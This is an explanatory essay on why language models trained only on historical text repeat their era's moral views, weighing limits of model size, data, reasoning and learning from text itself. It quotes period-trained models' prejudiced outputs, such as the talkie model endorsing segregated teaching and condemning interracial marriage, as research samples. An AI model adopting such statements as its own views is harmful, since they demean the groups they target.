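# Why a language model trained on historical text fails to criticise its era: limits of size, data and reasoning versus limits of learning from text

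## Period-trained models and four explanations for their silence

A period-trained model is a language model trained from scratch only on text written before a chosen cutoff date. It is also called a vintage, historical or time-locked model. Historians and economists build these models to study how people of a period thought, and machine-learning researchers use them to test what a model can work out about things absent from its training text. On moral questions, the models mostly repeat the views of their time. Nobody yet knows whether a larger or better-trained model would do otherwise, because researchers have not run most of the experiments needed to find out.

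One such model is talkie, whose training text stops at the end of 1930. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) reports that talkie was asked whether it would let a Black professor teach its child. It answered that it would not, because "the association would be injurious to him", and that Black professors should keep to Black pupils. Segregated schooling was lawful in much of the United States in 1930, and the answer contains no criticism of it.

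A single reply is weak evidence because a language model samples its answers and may give a different one next time. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) took twelve questions on contested moral matters from old opinion surveys, rewrote each as an unfinished sentence, and had talkie complete every sentence 25 times with random sampling. They then picked one completion per sentence, giving priority to the side that talkie took most often. On marriage between a man and a woman of different races, the chosen completion was "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". On spanking a child who misbehaves, talkie's completions fell on both sides, but the chosen one called the practice justifiable.

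GPT-5.5, a 2026 model from OpenAI, took the opposite side from talkie on ten of the same twelve sentences. Yakura and colleagues deliberately picked contested topics, so this proportion does not estimate how often the two models would disagree on moral questions in general. Eight of the items came from Gallup questions first asked between the mid-1930s and 1969, and talkie's majority side matched the public's on five of them, so talkie is not a substitute for an opinion poll. Those polls are all later than talkie's text, so the mismatches could as easily be changes of opinion after 1930 as errors in the model.

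### What training does

A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model goes through a corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it assigned to the actual next token. A training algorithm makes small adjustments to the parameters to lower this score.

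Suppose a corpus contains many sentences that open "A woman's proper place is", and nineteen in twenty of them continue with "the home". The model with the best possible score gives "the home" a probability of 0.95. The score does not depend on whether the sentence is true or fair. Owain Evans, the researcher who named vintage models, makes the general point in *Vintage Large Language Models* that this stage trains a model to imitate text rather than to say true things.

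A pretrained model only continues text, and post-training teaches it to answer questions. Most current chatbots learn this from answers written by present-day people or other AI models, which would carry present-day values into a period-trained model. The talkie team therefore looked for old texts that were already structured as questions and answers. According to talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, the project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, they trained the model on instruction-response pairs extracted from etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, then applied reinforcement learning in which another language model judged the replies.

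That choice affected the chat version's answers. The history newsletter Res Obscura, whose author tested talkie before its release, asked 100 separate copies of the model "what year is it?" and got a median answer of about 1860. Its article *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* traces much of the chat version's voice to manuals such as an etiquette book of 1859, and finds ample knowledge of the 1920s in the pretrained version. The reply about the Black professor came from the chat version, so it may reflect a few Victorian manuals as well as the 260 billion tokens of pretraining text. Finding out what talkie learned from its era therefore requires examining the pretrained version too.

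### The models and their size

Four models matter most here. Ranke-4B is a family of models with the same design but different cutoffs, which daily.dev lists as 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946. A group at the University of Zurich presented it in 2025 and named it after the historian Leopold von Ranke. GPT-1900, by Michael Hla, uses English text from before 1900. TypewriterLM, described in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), has a cutoff of 1913, the last year before the First World War. Almost 98 percent of its corpus came from digitised books in Harvard's library, and it was trained on the whole corpus about two and a half times. The largest is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released in April 2026. *Introducing talkie* (2026) lists its training data as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law.

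| Model | Parameters | Tokens in corpus | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | about 22 billion | 1900 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion | five dates, 1913 to 1946 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion | 1913 |
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion | end of 1930 |
| Inkling (a general model of 2026, for comparison) | 975 billion, 41 billion active | 45 trillion | present day |

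(The token count for GPT-1900 comes from the file name of one of its released versions.)

There are many smaller projects besides these four. Luo and colleagues also tested Mr. Chatterbox, a model with 340 million parameters trained on Victorian British texts, and TimeCapsuleLLM, which has 1.22 billion parameters and was trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the programmer Cristi Constantin built a model with 340 million parameters and a 1900 cutoff for about $80. Other projects use languages other than English. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes a model of classical Chinese.

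The builders of these models mostly wanted to reproduce a period's views rather than criticise them. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, who built Ranke-4B, argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove hindsight from a model trained on modern text. They report that their models reproduce the beliefs, uncertainties and normative judgments of a period more reliably than prompted modern ones do. A model that condemned the customs of 1913 too readily would be less useful to a historian, who would suspect that later text had slipped into its corpus. The same faithfulness counts as a failure, and needs explaining, when the question is whether a model can see past its era.

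The cutoff also helps with this second inquiry. When GPT-5.5 approves of interracial marriage, it could be repeating the many modern texts that do. If a model with a clean 1930 cutoff condemned segregation, it would have had to take that view from dissenting writers of its period or reach it by reasoning.

In April 2026 Levine and colleagues wrote that they were training a larger version of talkie, at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and hoped to release it that summer. There is no sign of a release as of early December 2026. Yakura and colleagues, writing in September, still used the 13-billion-parameter version and counted it among the largest models of its kind.

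All of these models are small by current standards. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) describes a general model with 975 billion parameters, trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Gölge (2026), in *Machine Learns*, reports a trillion parameters for Mistral Large 4, released in November 2026. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so each token passes through only a fraction of the parameters, 41 billion in Inkling and about 52 billion in Mistral Large 4. Inkling has only about three times as many active parameters as talkie, but it was trained on more than 170 times as much data. By the usual rule of thumb, training compute grows with active parameters multiplied by tokens, so Inkling took roughly 550 times as much computation as talkie.

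Experimenters with enough money can make a period-trained model very much larger, but they can give it only several times more genuine historical text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, at least four times what talkie has been trained on. That is still a small fraction of the 50 trillion words that Evans guesses a state-of-the-art model might need.

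### Four explanations

Suppose talkie defends some accepted practice of 1930 in each of a hundred samples, and further probing reveals no better answer. This could have four causes, and an experimenter would test for each by changing a different part of the system.

The model may be too small, a capacity limit that more parameters would remove without any change to the corpus. Criticism of a widely accepted practice is a small part of what a period printed, and a model with limited capacity scores better in training by learning the common patterns first. It may learn the majority's phrases without the minority's arguments. If so, larger models trained on the same text should begin to produce the criticism. If the cause lies elsewhere, adding parameters should leave the model's moral verdicts about the same.

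Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie, which offers a partial check on whether model size explains the silence. The twin has the same architecture and training compute but learned from present-day web pages. If it produces criticism of segregated teaching, then 13 billion parameters are enough for a model to produce it when the corpus states that criticism plainly and often. They might still be too few to retain the criticism from a handful of dissenting pamphlets, or to reach it by inference. Yakura and colleagues name the twin as the closer comparison for talkie, but their own experiment used GPT-5.5. That model differs from talkie in size, post-training and corpus, so the experiment cannot show which difference was responsible for the ten opposed verdicts out of twelve.

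Under a data limit, the model is large enough but has trained on too little text, or on text of too poor quality. A model of the same size should then start to criticise the practice once it trains on more or better text from before the same cutoff. Polay and colleagues make a version of this argument, noting that talkie's corpus seems to contain only printed sources in English, that much of the past never reached print, that much of what was printed has no digital copy, and that archives favour the people who held power. Talkie's text also contains mistakes made by the software that reads scanned pages. Levine and colleagues suspect that these errors, together with the mix of subjects, explain why talkie trails its modern twin on some standard tests.

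What the experiment tests depends on which text the experimenter adds. Another hundred billion tokens of the same books and newspapers would test the effect of quantity. Diaries and letters by the people whom a practice harmed would also raise the dissent share, the fraction of text on the practice that argues against it. A model that then objected might only be repeating what it had newly read. Polay and colleagues want those voices in the corpus for good historical reasons, but to diagnose the model's silence, an experimenter would have to report how much dissent the new text added.

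The model may also have learned everything it needs to criticise its era but fail to put it together. A period's writers may affirm a general principle and also record facts that, combined with it, condemn a practice. A model that can continue either kind of text but never draws the conclusion has a reasoning limit. Something similar happened in Yakura and colleagues' experiment, in which 121 people conversed with talkie. Participants often challenged its reasoning, or pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups by another standard. This inconsistency at most suggests a reasoning limit, because a model trained on two sets of authors with different views will sound inconsistent even if each author was consistent.

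To test for a reasoning limit, an experimenter would keep the same pretrained model and train it to work step by step in a subject without moral content, as Hla has done with GPT-1900 in physics. If reasoning was the obstacle, the model's moral verdicts should shift even though it has read nothing new about morality. If the model never absorbed the relevant principle or facts, better reasoning will not change its verdicts.

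The last possibility is a structural ceiling, a limit that remains even as parameters, period text and reasoning ability all grow. The worry is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what its era wrote, so improving the model makes it a better imitator of the era, including its prejudices. Polay and colleagues claim that models "cannot represent perspectives or facts outside of the dataset", but they offer no experiment to support this, and taken literally it looks too strong. Levine and colleagues gave talkie examples of Python, a programming language some sixty years younger than its cutoff, and it wrote a correct function for undoing a simple cipher. It only had to change a plus sign to a minus in a function already in the prompt, but its corpus could not have taught it Python. Whether a model can do something comparable with a moral conclusion remains open.

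If the cause is a limit on what can be learned from text, a model's moral verdicts should stay the same as the experimenter enlarges the model, adds text and improves its reasoning. But they would also stay the same if the experiment stopped too early, so this result alone is weak evidence. It would be stronger evidence if, over the same range, the models kept getting better at other things that their corpus does not spell out, and stronger still if the larger models moved closer to the majority opinion of their period.

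These explanations can also be true together. A small model may be unable to benefit from more text, and a large one may have too little text to make use of its parameters. Increasing size or data alone would then make no difference, even if increasing both would make a large one. Comparing existing models cannot separate the two effects, because talkie has more parameters and more training tokens than the other three, and all four differ in cutoff, sources, cleaning and post-training.

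### What hangs on the answer

It is hard to test whether an AI trained on today's text could notice today's moral errors, because there is no agreed list of them. One participant in Yakura and colleagues' study wondered, after using talkie, which present beliefs future generations will find shocking. Most readers could name several such beliefs from 1930, and a model trained only on text up to 1930 has not read how later generations judged them. Testing such a model is about as close as anyone can come to a test with known answers.

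The practical lesson depends heavily on which explanation is correct. If talkie fails to criticise its era because it is too small or was trained on too little text, then models like Inkling, trained with hundreds of times the compute, may already have overcome the problem, and talkie's failures are weak evidence about them. If the cause is poor reasoning, progress depends on whether a model can apply its training in step-by-step reasoning to the moral assumptions in its own corpus. If the limit lies in learning from text itself, a larger model would produce more fluent defences of present opinion, and correction would have to come from a source other than the text.

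The comparison between the two eras is imperfect because companies post-train current models toward values they choose, and because a modern corpus holds a longer record of people changing their minds. That record includes the whole of the argument that was still unfinished in talkie's sources by 1930.

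## Whether learning from text sets a ceiling on values

The argument for a structural ceiling is based on the score that pretraining minimises and on what a model with the best possible score would write. It does not depend on how the model works internally.

### What a perfect predictor would write

Let p(x | c) be the share of cases in which period authors who had written the words c went on to the token x. Let q(x | c) be the probability that the model gives x in the same place. The model's average score after c, called the cross-entropy, is

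L = −Σ p(x | c) log q(x | c)

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ p log p splits this into two parts:

L = −Σ p log p + Σ p log (p / q)

The sum −Σ p log p is the entropy. It measures how unpredictable the authors were, and changing the model doesn't affect it. The remaining sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities q are from the authors' frequencies p. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. A model therefore gets the lowest possible score only if it reproduces the authors' frequencies exactly.

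In the earlier example, "A woman's proper place is", suppose every continuation other than "the home" counts as a single alternative. A model that gives "the home" its true frequency, 0.95, scores about 0.199, using natural logarithms. A model that gives it 0.80, and so gives the alternative four times its true frequency, gets a worse score of about 0.292. Training would push the second model towards 0.95 even if its lower figure came from sound moral reasoning. More parameters and more text of the same kind also bring the model's distribution, q, closer to the text's distribution, p. This removes the model's departures from its era, including any criticism that the era's authors did not write.

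*Wieszcz-XIX* gives a small example from two of its Polish models, which were prompted with a period phrase meaning "The Jewish question in Galicia". The 107-million-parameter model produced a stock figure of the period's antisemitism, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-parameter model imitated a demographic study, with invented statistics that contradicted each other within three lines. The larger model's prejudice was more scholarly in tone and no weaker, though one sample from each model cannot establish a trend. The researchers treat such output as evidence that the model has learned its target distribution.

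Felin and Holweg (2024) take the argument further with a thought experiment about a model trained on everything published by 1633, the year of Galileo's trial. Its corpus might include Copernicus, but texts that put the Earth at the centre, including Aristotle, Ptolemy and the textbooks that taught them, would vastly outnumber his. Felin and Holweg conclude that the model would classify Galileo's view as delusional. They add that it could not distinguish Galileo's claim from the astrology of his near-contemporary Tycho Brahe, and would be more likely to endorse the astrology because it was popular.

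Retraining a modern model on historical text cannot settle whether learning from text sets a ceiling on values, because the model has already been trained on modern text. For example, a LessWrong post, *Can a language model discover heliocentrism*, describes training Qwen2.5-7B further on old astronomical texts, but Qwen's original training data almost certainly included modern astronomy.

Work on scientific discovery offers a reason to doubt that scale would help. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, observes that Newton's theory of gravity fitted nearly every measurement before Einstein replaced it, so a system that learned only by reducing its errors would have found almost nothing to correct. Newton's theory did get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong, which gave physicists an error to explain. The problem looks worse for moral criticism, because when every writer in a corpus accepts a practice,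 the wrongness of the practice doesn't make any word harder to predict.

### Three different ceilings

People who believe in a ceiling may mean any of three things, and evidence against one of them can leave the others standing.

People who say that learning from text sets a ceiling on a model's values may mean that the training objective sets it, because pretraining rewards the model for imitating its era. If so, a pretrained model should condemn a practice about as often as writers in the same context did. The claim would be wrong if a model condemned the practice clearly more often than those writers did, and if the gap widened as the model got better at predicting period text. If the gap narrowed instead, the extra condemnations were probably just errors in imitation.

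A ceiling of information exists when the text lacks premises that the criticism needs, and no objective or amount of reasoning could make up for them. The historian Tom Moynihan describes a likely case in 80,000 Hours' *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*. Until the 18th century, he argues, almost nobody could think of human extinction as a permanent loss, because people assumed that whatever can happen will happen again and again. Even the Roman poet Lucretius, who thought the world would one day perish, denied that any kind of creature could have a last member. If humanity would always return, its disappearance mattered little morally. Moynihan does not think these people were less intelligent than we are. The assumption weakened in the 1800s, as geologists and others came to see intelligence as a recent arrival on Earth. A model trained on text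 up to 1600 would probably meet the same obstacle at any size.

An investigator can refute an information ceiling by examining the corpus rather than the model. This involves finding premises in the period text and writing out a sound argument from them to the criticism. Whether such an argument exists can differ for each practice and each cutoff.

With a ceiling of disposition, the model can derive the criticism but does not assert it. It defends segregated schools when asked for its opinion, yet when asked to write a speech for an opponent of them, it produces a good argument that nobody in its corpus had made. Two results would count against this explanation. If neither prompting nor light retraining brings out the argument, the model probably lacks the ability. If larger models start to make the criticism unprompted, the smaller models did fail to assert it, but the limit was not a ceiling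 because it disappeared with size.

### Form, meaning and cultural technology

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make the more radical claim that text alone cannot teach a system what words mean. They define meaning as a relation, M ⊆ E × I, between expressions (E) and the intentions (I) that people use them to convey. In their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intention behind it. Intentions concern things outside language, and a system trained only to predict text is given only the expressions.

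Their example is an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands and learns to predict how one islander answers the other. It then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but then the remaining islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" with the objects they name, so it can only reply with praise that fitted similar messages before. When she needs a weapon against a bear, it cannot help. Listening for longer would not have changed this, because the cable never carried the connection between words and things.

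Bender and Koller's argument also applies to moral criticism, though they do not discuss it. A model trained on period text might learn that "cruel" often appears near "whip" without learning anything about pain. It would have no basis for recognising cruelty where period authors did not use the word. This would be the strictest kind of information ceiling, since no text would contain what the model lacks.

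There are two reasons to doubt that the argument extends that far. First, the octopus fails at tasks that connect words to physical objects, whereas much moral criticism connects sentences to other sentences. A reader can show that a law breaks a principle stated in its own preamble using only the text and some logic. Second, Bender and Koller concede that a large collection of computer code contains unit tests, which pair a program's input with its correct output, and that a learner equipped to recognise these could conceivably learn what programs do. Similarly, the case law in talkie's corpus sets out the facts of a dispute, a rule and a judgment, so a model could learn from it to apply principles to facts. But it would learn to apply them as the judges of the time did, with the same exceptions.

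Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group language models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use information others have gathered. In their account, individual humans create new beliefs and values, and the technologies transmit and organise them. Shalizi (2025), one of the paper's four authors, calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". On this view, talkie cannot be expected to criticise 1930, because it transmits and organises existing values and does not create new ones.

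Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, had developed the idea earlier with Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy. Big Think's *Young children trounce large language models in a simple problem-solving task* illustrates it with a world where only birds fly: a language model trained there would never propose an aeroplane if asked for a flying machine. Gopnik told the magazine that AI systems would need "embodied active, curious intervention and experimentation on the real world".

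Part of this position follows from the formula. Farrell and colleagues note that models reproduce the probabilities of text on average, so they are most accurate about what is common in their training data. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes this as a trade-off in which training improves performance in common situations but worsens it in rare ones, to the detriment of small groups and of anything new. This matters when opponents of a practice wrote one page in a thousand. But only a model of limited size has to make this trade-off, because a perfect predictor matches rare contexts as exactly as common ones. The trade-off is therefore evidence for a capacity limit, not a structural ceiling.

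The cultural-technology view leaves more room for a model to criticise its era than the view's summary suggests. Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day form new beliefs and goals. They also think present models could reveal patterns across texts that no single person has noticed. One such pattern could be a conflict between what a period's moralists taught and what its factory inspectors recorded. A very good retrieval system might put the two side by side, although a person might still have to ask the right question.

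### What a corpus contains besides majority opinion

Felin and Holweg's 1633 model gives the majority view because they assume its answer depends on how often a claim appears in the whole corpus. The formula instead contains p(x | c), the frequency of a continuation after particular words, and changing those words can change the answer completely. *Wieszcz-XIX* reports that its larger model, given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", wrote a birth notice with no ethnic subject.

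A model that imitates an era's writing faithfully will also imitate its dissenters. Suppose one writer in 200 opposed a practice, the rest defended it, and an opponent was 1,000 times as likely as a defender to write a certain opening paragraph. Given that paragraph, the odds that the writer is an opponent rise from 1:199 to 1,000:199, so a perfect predictor would continue as an opponent about five times in six. This argument has a limit, because a model that continues an abolitionist's pamphlet in an abolitionist's voice is still imitating.

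Period texts also contain reasoning, and a model sometimes has to do some of that reasoning to predict the result. If a grocer's bill lists 3 shillings and 4 pence and then 2 shillings and 9 pence, the next entry is the total, 6 shillings and 1 penny. A model predicting thousands of different bills will score better if it can add than if it memorises totals. Similarly, a model that can follow an argument should predict the end of a sermon or a legal opinion better than one that only knows which phrases go together. It could then apply what it learns from arguments about contracts or theology to slavery.

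Training a model to predict text can also teach it to stop short of an argument's conclusion. Suppose period authors argue carefully from equal human worth but regularly abandon that reasoning when they reach the position of women. The model that best predicts their writing learns both the reasoning and the habit of abandoning it there. Experiments on coherent errors test when a model keeps such a habit.

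The imitation argument also has a gap that larger models do not close. The score constrains a model's predictions only after text that occurs in its corpus. If a prompt contains something no period author faced, p(x | c) is undefined, and the model's answer depends on how it generalises. Talkie was in this position when it wrote its Python function. A model may also be in this position when asked to compare two practices that its authors never discussed together. In that case, we cannot predict from the formula whether its answer will be conventional.

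Finally, pretraining can be followed by reinforcement learning, which changes the objective by rewarding answers that meet some standard, whether or not they resemble existing text. Zahavy describes systems trained in part by automatic checking that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and then produced verified solutions to open research questions. These results are hard to reconcile with Felin and Holweg's 2024 claim that language models merely repeat the words associated with reasoning. Bender and Koller's argument does not cover such systems, because they define a language model as one trained only to predict strings.

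Changing the training objective requires a new standard for judging answers. Evans lists three sources of good examples for training: human raters, algorithms that can check an answer, and the historical record. Algorithms can check a proof but not whether child labour is wrong. Present-day raters could judge that, but they would introduce their own values, which the experiment must keep out. Using the historical record would mean training the model to imitate it again. That leaves narrower standards, such as valid inference on non-moral problems, which the test for a reasoning limit would reward.

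### How people have reasoned their way out of accepted views

Humans also learn much of their morality from the people and books around them, yet some come to condemn what nearly everyone accepts. The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar explain part of this by consistency reasoning. A person notices that they have judged two cases differently, though the cases seem alike in every morally relevant respect. They look for a relevant difference, and if they find none, they must either live with the inconsistency or revise the judgment that is harder to defend.

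Suppose a man in 1880 believes that anyone who pays taxes should have a vote, and that women should not vote. He knows a widow who pays taxes on her own property. He may say that women cannot understand politics, a factual claim that evidence can test. If the claim proves false, he has to give up one of his two beliefs about voting. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, note that Kumar and Campbell expect resolving such conflicts to bring progress only when people have accurate factual beliefs. These include beliefs about what members of a group are like, such as whether women do well in demanding jobs, and about how the group is treated and what harm it suffers.

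A corpus can contain everything this process needs: the principle, the two cases and the facts. But pretraining gives the model no incentive to resolve the conflict. Cross-entropy loss does not penalise a model for endorsing equality after one prompt and rejecting it after another. If period authors did the same, the inconsistent model scores better than a consistent one.

Consistency also doesn't determine which of two conflicting beliefs to give up. The man of 1880 could resolve his inconsistency by deciding that paying taxes entitles nobody to a vote. Zahavy argues similarly that an AI could plausibly have noticed that Maxwell's equations conflict with Newton's absolute time, much as a programmer finds a bug, but that finding a conflict is different from choosing the right way to resolve it.

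Philosophers disagree about how much consistency reasoning has contributed to history. According to Rehren and Blunden, Kumar and Campbell cite three studies as evidence that it can change minds, all on how the order in which people read moral dilemmas affects their judgments. In one study, participants judged two ways of sacrificing one person to save five. They were more likely to rate the two alike if they first read the version in which someone pushes a person to their death. Kumar and Campbell think these participants noticed that the cases were similar. Rehren and Blunden reply that other explanations fit the results, and that such dilemmas reveal little about racial or sexual equality. They conclude that nobody knows yet whether moral reasoning causes moral progress.

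Kumar and May are more optimistic in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*. They cite an experiment in which students who studied an argument against eating factory-farmed meat bought slightly more meatless meals over the following weeks than students who studied an argument for charitable giving.

That dispute is about what changes whole societies, whereas an information ceiling is a claim about what anyone could have inferred. One person who made the inference is therefore enough to refute it for that question and date. For example, around 1785 the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, then a capital crime in England. He never published the essay, which first appeared in 1978, edited by the literary scholar Louis Crompton.

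Bentham started from the principle that the law should punish only acts that do harm, and he examined the harms that other writers had attributed to sex between men. Some held that it made men weak. Bentham answered that it was common among the Greeks and Romans, who were formidable soldiers. Others feared that it would reduce the population, and he replied that by this standard monks deserved a worse punishment. That reply relies purely on consistency, since his readers tolerated one group of men who fathered no children while hanging another. Having rejected the alleged harms, he found little left except disgust, which he did not accept as grounds for punishment.

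These premises were available in print. Cesare Beccaria and Claude Adrien Helvétius had published versions of the principle of utility by 1764, and educated readers knew their ancient history. So there was no information ceiling on this question in the books of 1785. But most writers derived the opposite of Bentham's conclusion from scripture and natural-law theory, which were in the same libraries, and a model could do the same without any error in reasoning.

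Bentham's example is much weaker evidence against a ceiling set by the training objective. Thousands of people had read the same books, and hardly any are known to have written anything similar. A model that perfectly imitated the readers of 1785 would reach his conclusion about as rarely as they did. His essay shows that the inference was possible, but it gives no reason to expect it from a system trained to write what was usual.

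Bentham worked out his argument but did not publish it in his lifetime, so anyone who judged him by his published works could easily have supposed that he had no such argument. A model with a ceiling of disposition would likewise seem to lack arguments that it could make. The printed record also understates how much dissent there was.

Because Bentham's essay was published late, a model with a clean early cutoff cannot have copied it. Researchers could give such a model the principle and the historical facts, then see whether it reaches Bentham's conclusion and which objections it raises. By 1930 other authors had published defences of homosexuality, so talkie's cutoff is too late for a clean test.

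### What contact with victims adds

Bentham and other dissenters, however, had lived in the world as well as read about it. Many opponents of slavery had met enslaved people or seen a slave ship. Rehren and Blunden mention rival explanations of moral progress that give experience a larger role, including the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's view that people learn what is socially possible from experiments in living. If such experience is essential, human dissenters are poor evidence about what a text-trained model could do.

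The life of Thomas Clarkson, one of the founders of the British campaign against the slave trade, partly supports the objection. In 1785 he entered a Latin essay competition at Cambridge on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He knew little about the subject, so he worked from a dead slave trader's papers, conversations with officers who had been in the West Indies, and a book on Guinea by the Quaker Anthony Benezet. After winning the prize, he was riding to London when he concluded that if the essay was true, someone had to end the trade. He visited the docks of Bristol and Liverpool only later. Written evidence was therefore the main thing that persuaded him, but that evidence drew on other people's direct experience, and he already knew from his own life what pain was like.

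Kumar and May describe a modern case in which the contact took place in writing. Megan Phelps-Roper grew up in the Westboro Baptist Church, known for its hostile pickets against gay people and others. She left in 2012 after people she had befriended on Twitter pointed out inconsistencies in her beliefs. By her account, she needed both their arguments and their friendliness. Text was enough for this exchange, but it was written to her by people who answered her replies. A corpus contains many conversations, but it can't reply to the model trained on it.

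One way experience can contribute to values is by producing facts that people can write down. The University of London first admitted women to its degrees in 1878, and nobody could have recorded how women did in such experiments before they were tried. A model trained on London texts up to 1875 lacks that evidence, while one with a 1930 cutoff can have decades of it. People who had escaped slavery also wrote down what had happened to them, and an experimenter can check whether the corpus includes their testimony and add it if it doesn't.

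Experience can also make people care about facts they already knew. Many of Clarkson's contemporaries had read that captives died on slave ships and carried on as before. If this concern comes from direct experience, training a model on more testimony might improve its descriptions of suffering without changing its moral judgments.

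## Defining what counts as going beyond the corpus

If talkie condemned segregated schools, it might have copied a dissenter or reasoned its way there, and a present-day reader would approve either way. Only a conclusion that nobody had printed by 1930 would be strong evidence against a limit inherent in learning from text, so an experimenter has to score each answer by comparing it with the corpus.

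### Five grades of answer

An answer's grade depends on the model's training corpus as well as the wording, so two models can write the same sentence and earn different grades. An answer approving of interracial marriage gets the majority grade if GPT-5.5 writes it, but a model with an 1850 cutoff would have had few writers to copy that view from.

| Grade | Practice | What the model writes | What the corpus has to show |
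|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Segregated teaching, 1930 | Black professors should teach Black pupils | Most texts on the practice accept it |
| Dissent | Wives' lack of legal rights, 1870 | Wives should be their husbands' legal equals, as John Stuart Mill argued in 1869 | At least one text makes this argument |
| Aggregation | Flogging in schools | No offence justifies flogging a pupil | For each offence, most writers oppose flogging |
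| Extension | Keeping hens in small wire cages | The cages cause needless suffering | Texts state the principle, but none applies it to the cages |
| Rejection | Hunting a species until none are left, 1700 | A species can be lost for ever, so the hunters did a lasting wrong | Every text on the subject assumes that species cannot die out |

Aggregating writers' views can produce a position that none of them held. Suppose three schoolmasters write about flogging. One would flog only for lying, another only for theft and the third only for bullying. All three accept flogging, but two of the three oppose it for each offence, so a model that takes the majority view on each offence will reject it altogether. The model still adds little of its own, because its answer on each offence repeats what most of the writers had already said.

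The hens are an example of extension. Farmers began to keep large numbers of laying hens in small cages only after 1930, but a British law of 1911 had already made it an offence to cause an animal unnecessary suffering. An experimenter could describe the cages to talkie in neutral words and see whether it applies that principle to them.

Rejection is the hardest grade to earn and to verify. Until the late 1700s, most European naturalists assumed that no kind of animal could die out. Nobody who believed this could blame the sailors and settlers of Mauritius for wiping out the dodo. A model with a 1700 cutoff would have to output a reason to doubt this assumption, perhaps that travellers had stopped reporting dodos. But in lectures first published in 1705, the English scientist Robert Hooke suggested that some shellfish were extinct, so the same answer from a model with a 1710 cutoff might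 earn only the dissent grade.

A model that contradicted its period at random would sometimes arrive at a view we admire. To be graded as extension or rejection, an answer must therefore contain an argument built from premises or evidence in the corpus. Only these two grades count as going beyond the corpus. The experimenter also has to rule out criticism that leaked in from later text. The grades rank answers by how much the model adds, not by moral worth. Because the steps between grades are unequal, it makes more sense to count the answers in each grade than to average the grades.

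### How an imitator can outperform its sources

According to the imitation argument, a perfectly trained model reproduces the frequencies in its authors' writing, so it is not obvious how a model could even aggregate. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) shows one way, using chess. The researchers trained models with 50 million parameters on Lichess games written as lists of moves. They trained each model only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500, where a higher rating means a stronger player. They never gave it a board, the rules or the players' ratings. They then measured each model's rating by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

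The results depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choices are. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. If one move has a probability of 60 percent and its only alternative has 40, a temperature of 0.1 raises the first to about 98 percent. Close to zero, the model almost always plays the most probable move, which is roughly the move that most players in its data would choose.

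At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not play above its cap.

Zhang and colleagues prove that low temperature is necessary in their idealised setting. A model that copies a group of players, all facing the same positions, earns the average of their expected scores, and an average can't exceed the best player's score. Choosing the most common move removes this limit. The gains came mainly from a few positions, which fits the idea that weak players mostly play reasonable moves but blunder in different ways.

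The researchers suspect that the games capped at 1500 were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a player rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't resemble one rated 2000 in the same way. In support, they found that players' moves in common positions varied less as the rating cap rose. They also say that their results show errors being removed and give no evidence of novel abstract reasoning.

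On a moral question, the same setting can suppress dissent. If 5 percent of a model's continuations oppose a practice, a temperature of 0.5 reduces that to about 0.3 percent.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways for a model to outperform its sources: denoising, selection and generalisation. The chess result is a case of denoising, in which independent errors cancel. The researchers invented a world of fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each held some false beliefs about it, and trained models on what the experts wrote. A model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly, although each expert knew only 20 percent of the facts. The false beliefs were spread over many wrong answers, so the true answer was usually the most common. Moral errors tend not to be spread out in this way, because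 a period's writers often defend the same practice for the same reasons.

Selection can work even when most people share a misconception, if those who know better write more about the subject. When there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about what they knew, models in this experiment reached near-perfect accuracy even though each expert knew only 1 or 10 percent of the facts. A period corpus may not meet the condition that those who know better write more, because enslaved people knew most about what slavery did to them, but slaveholders, lawyers and politicians were far more likely to get into print.

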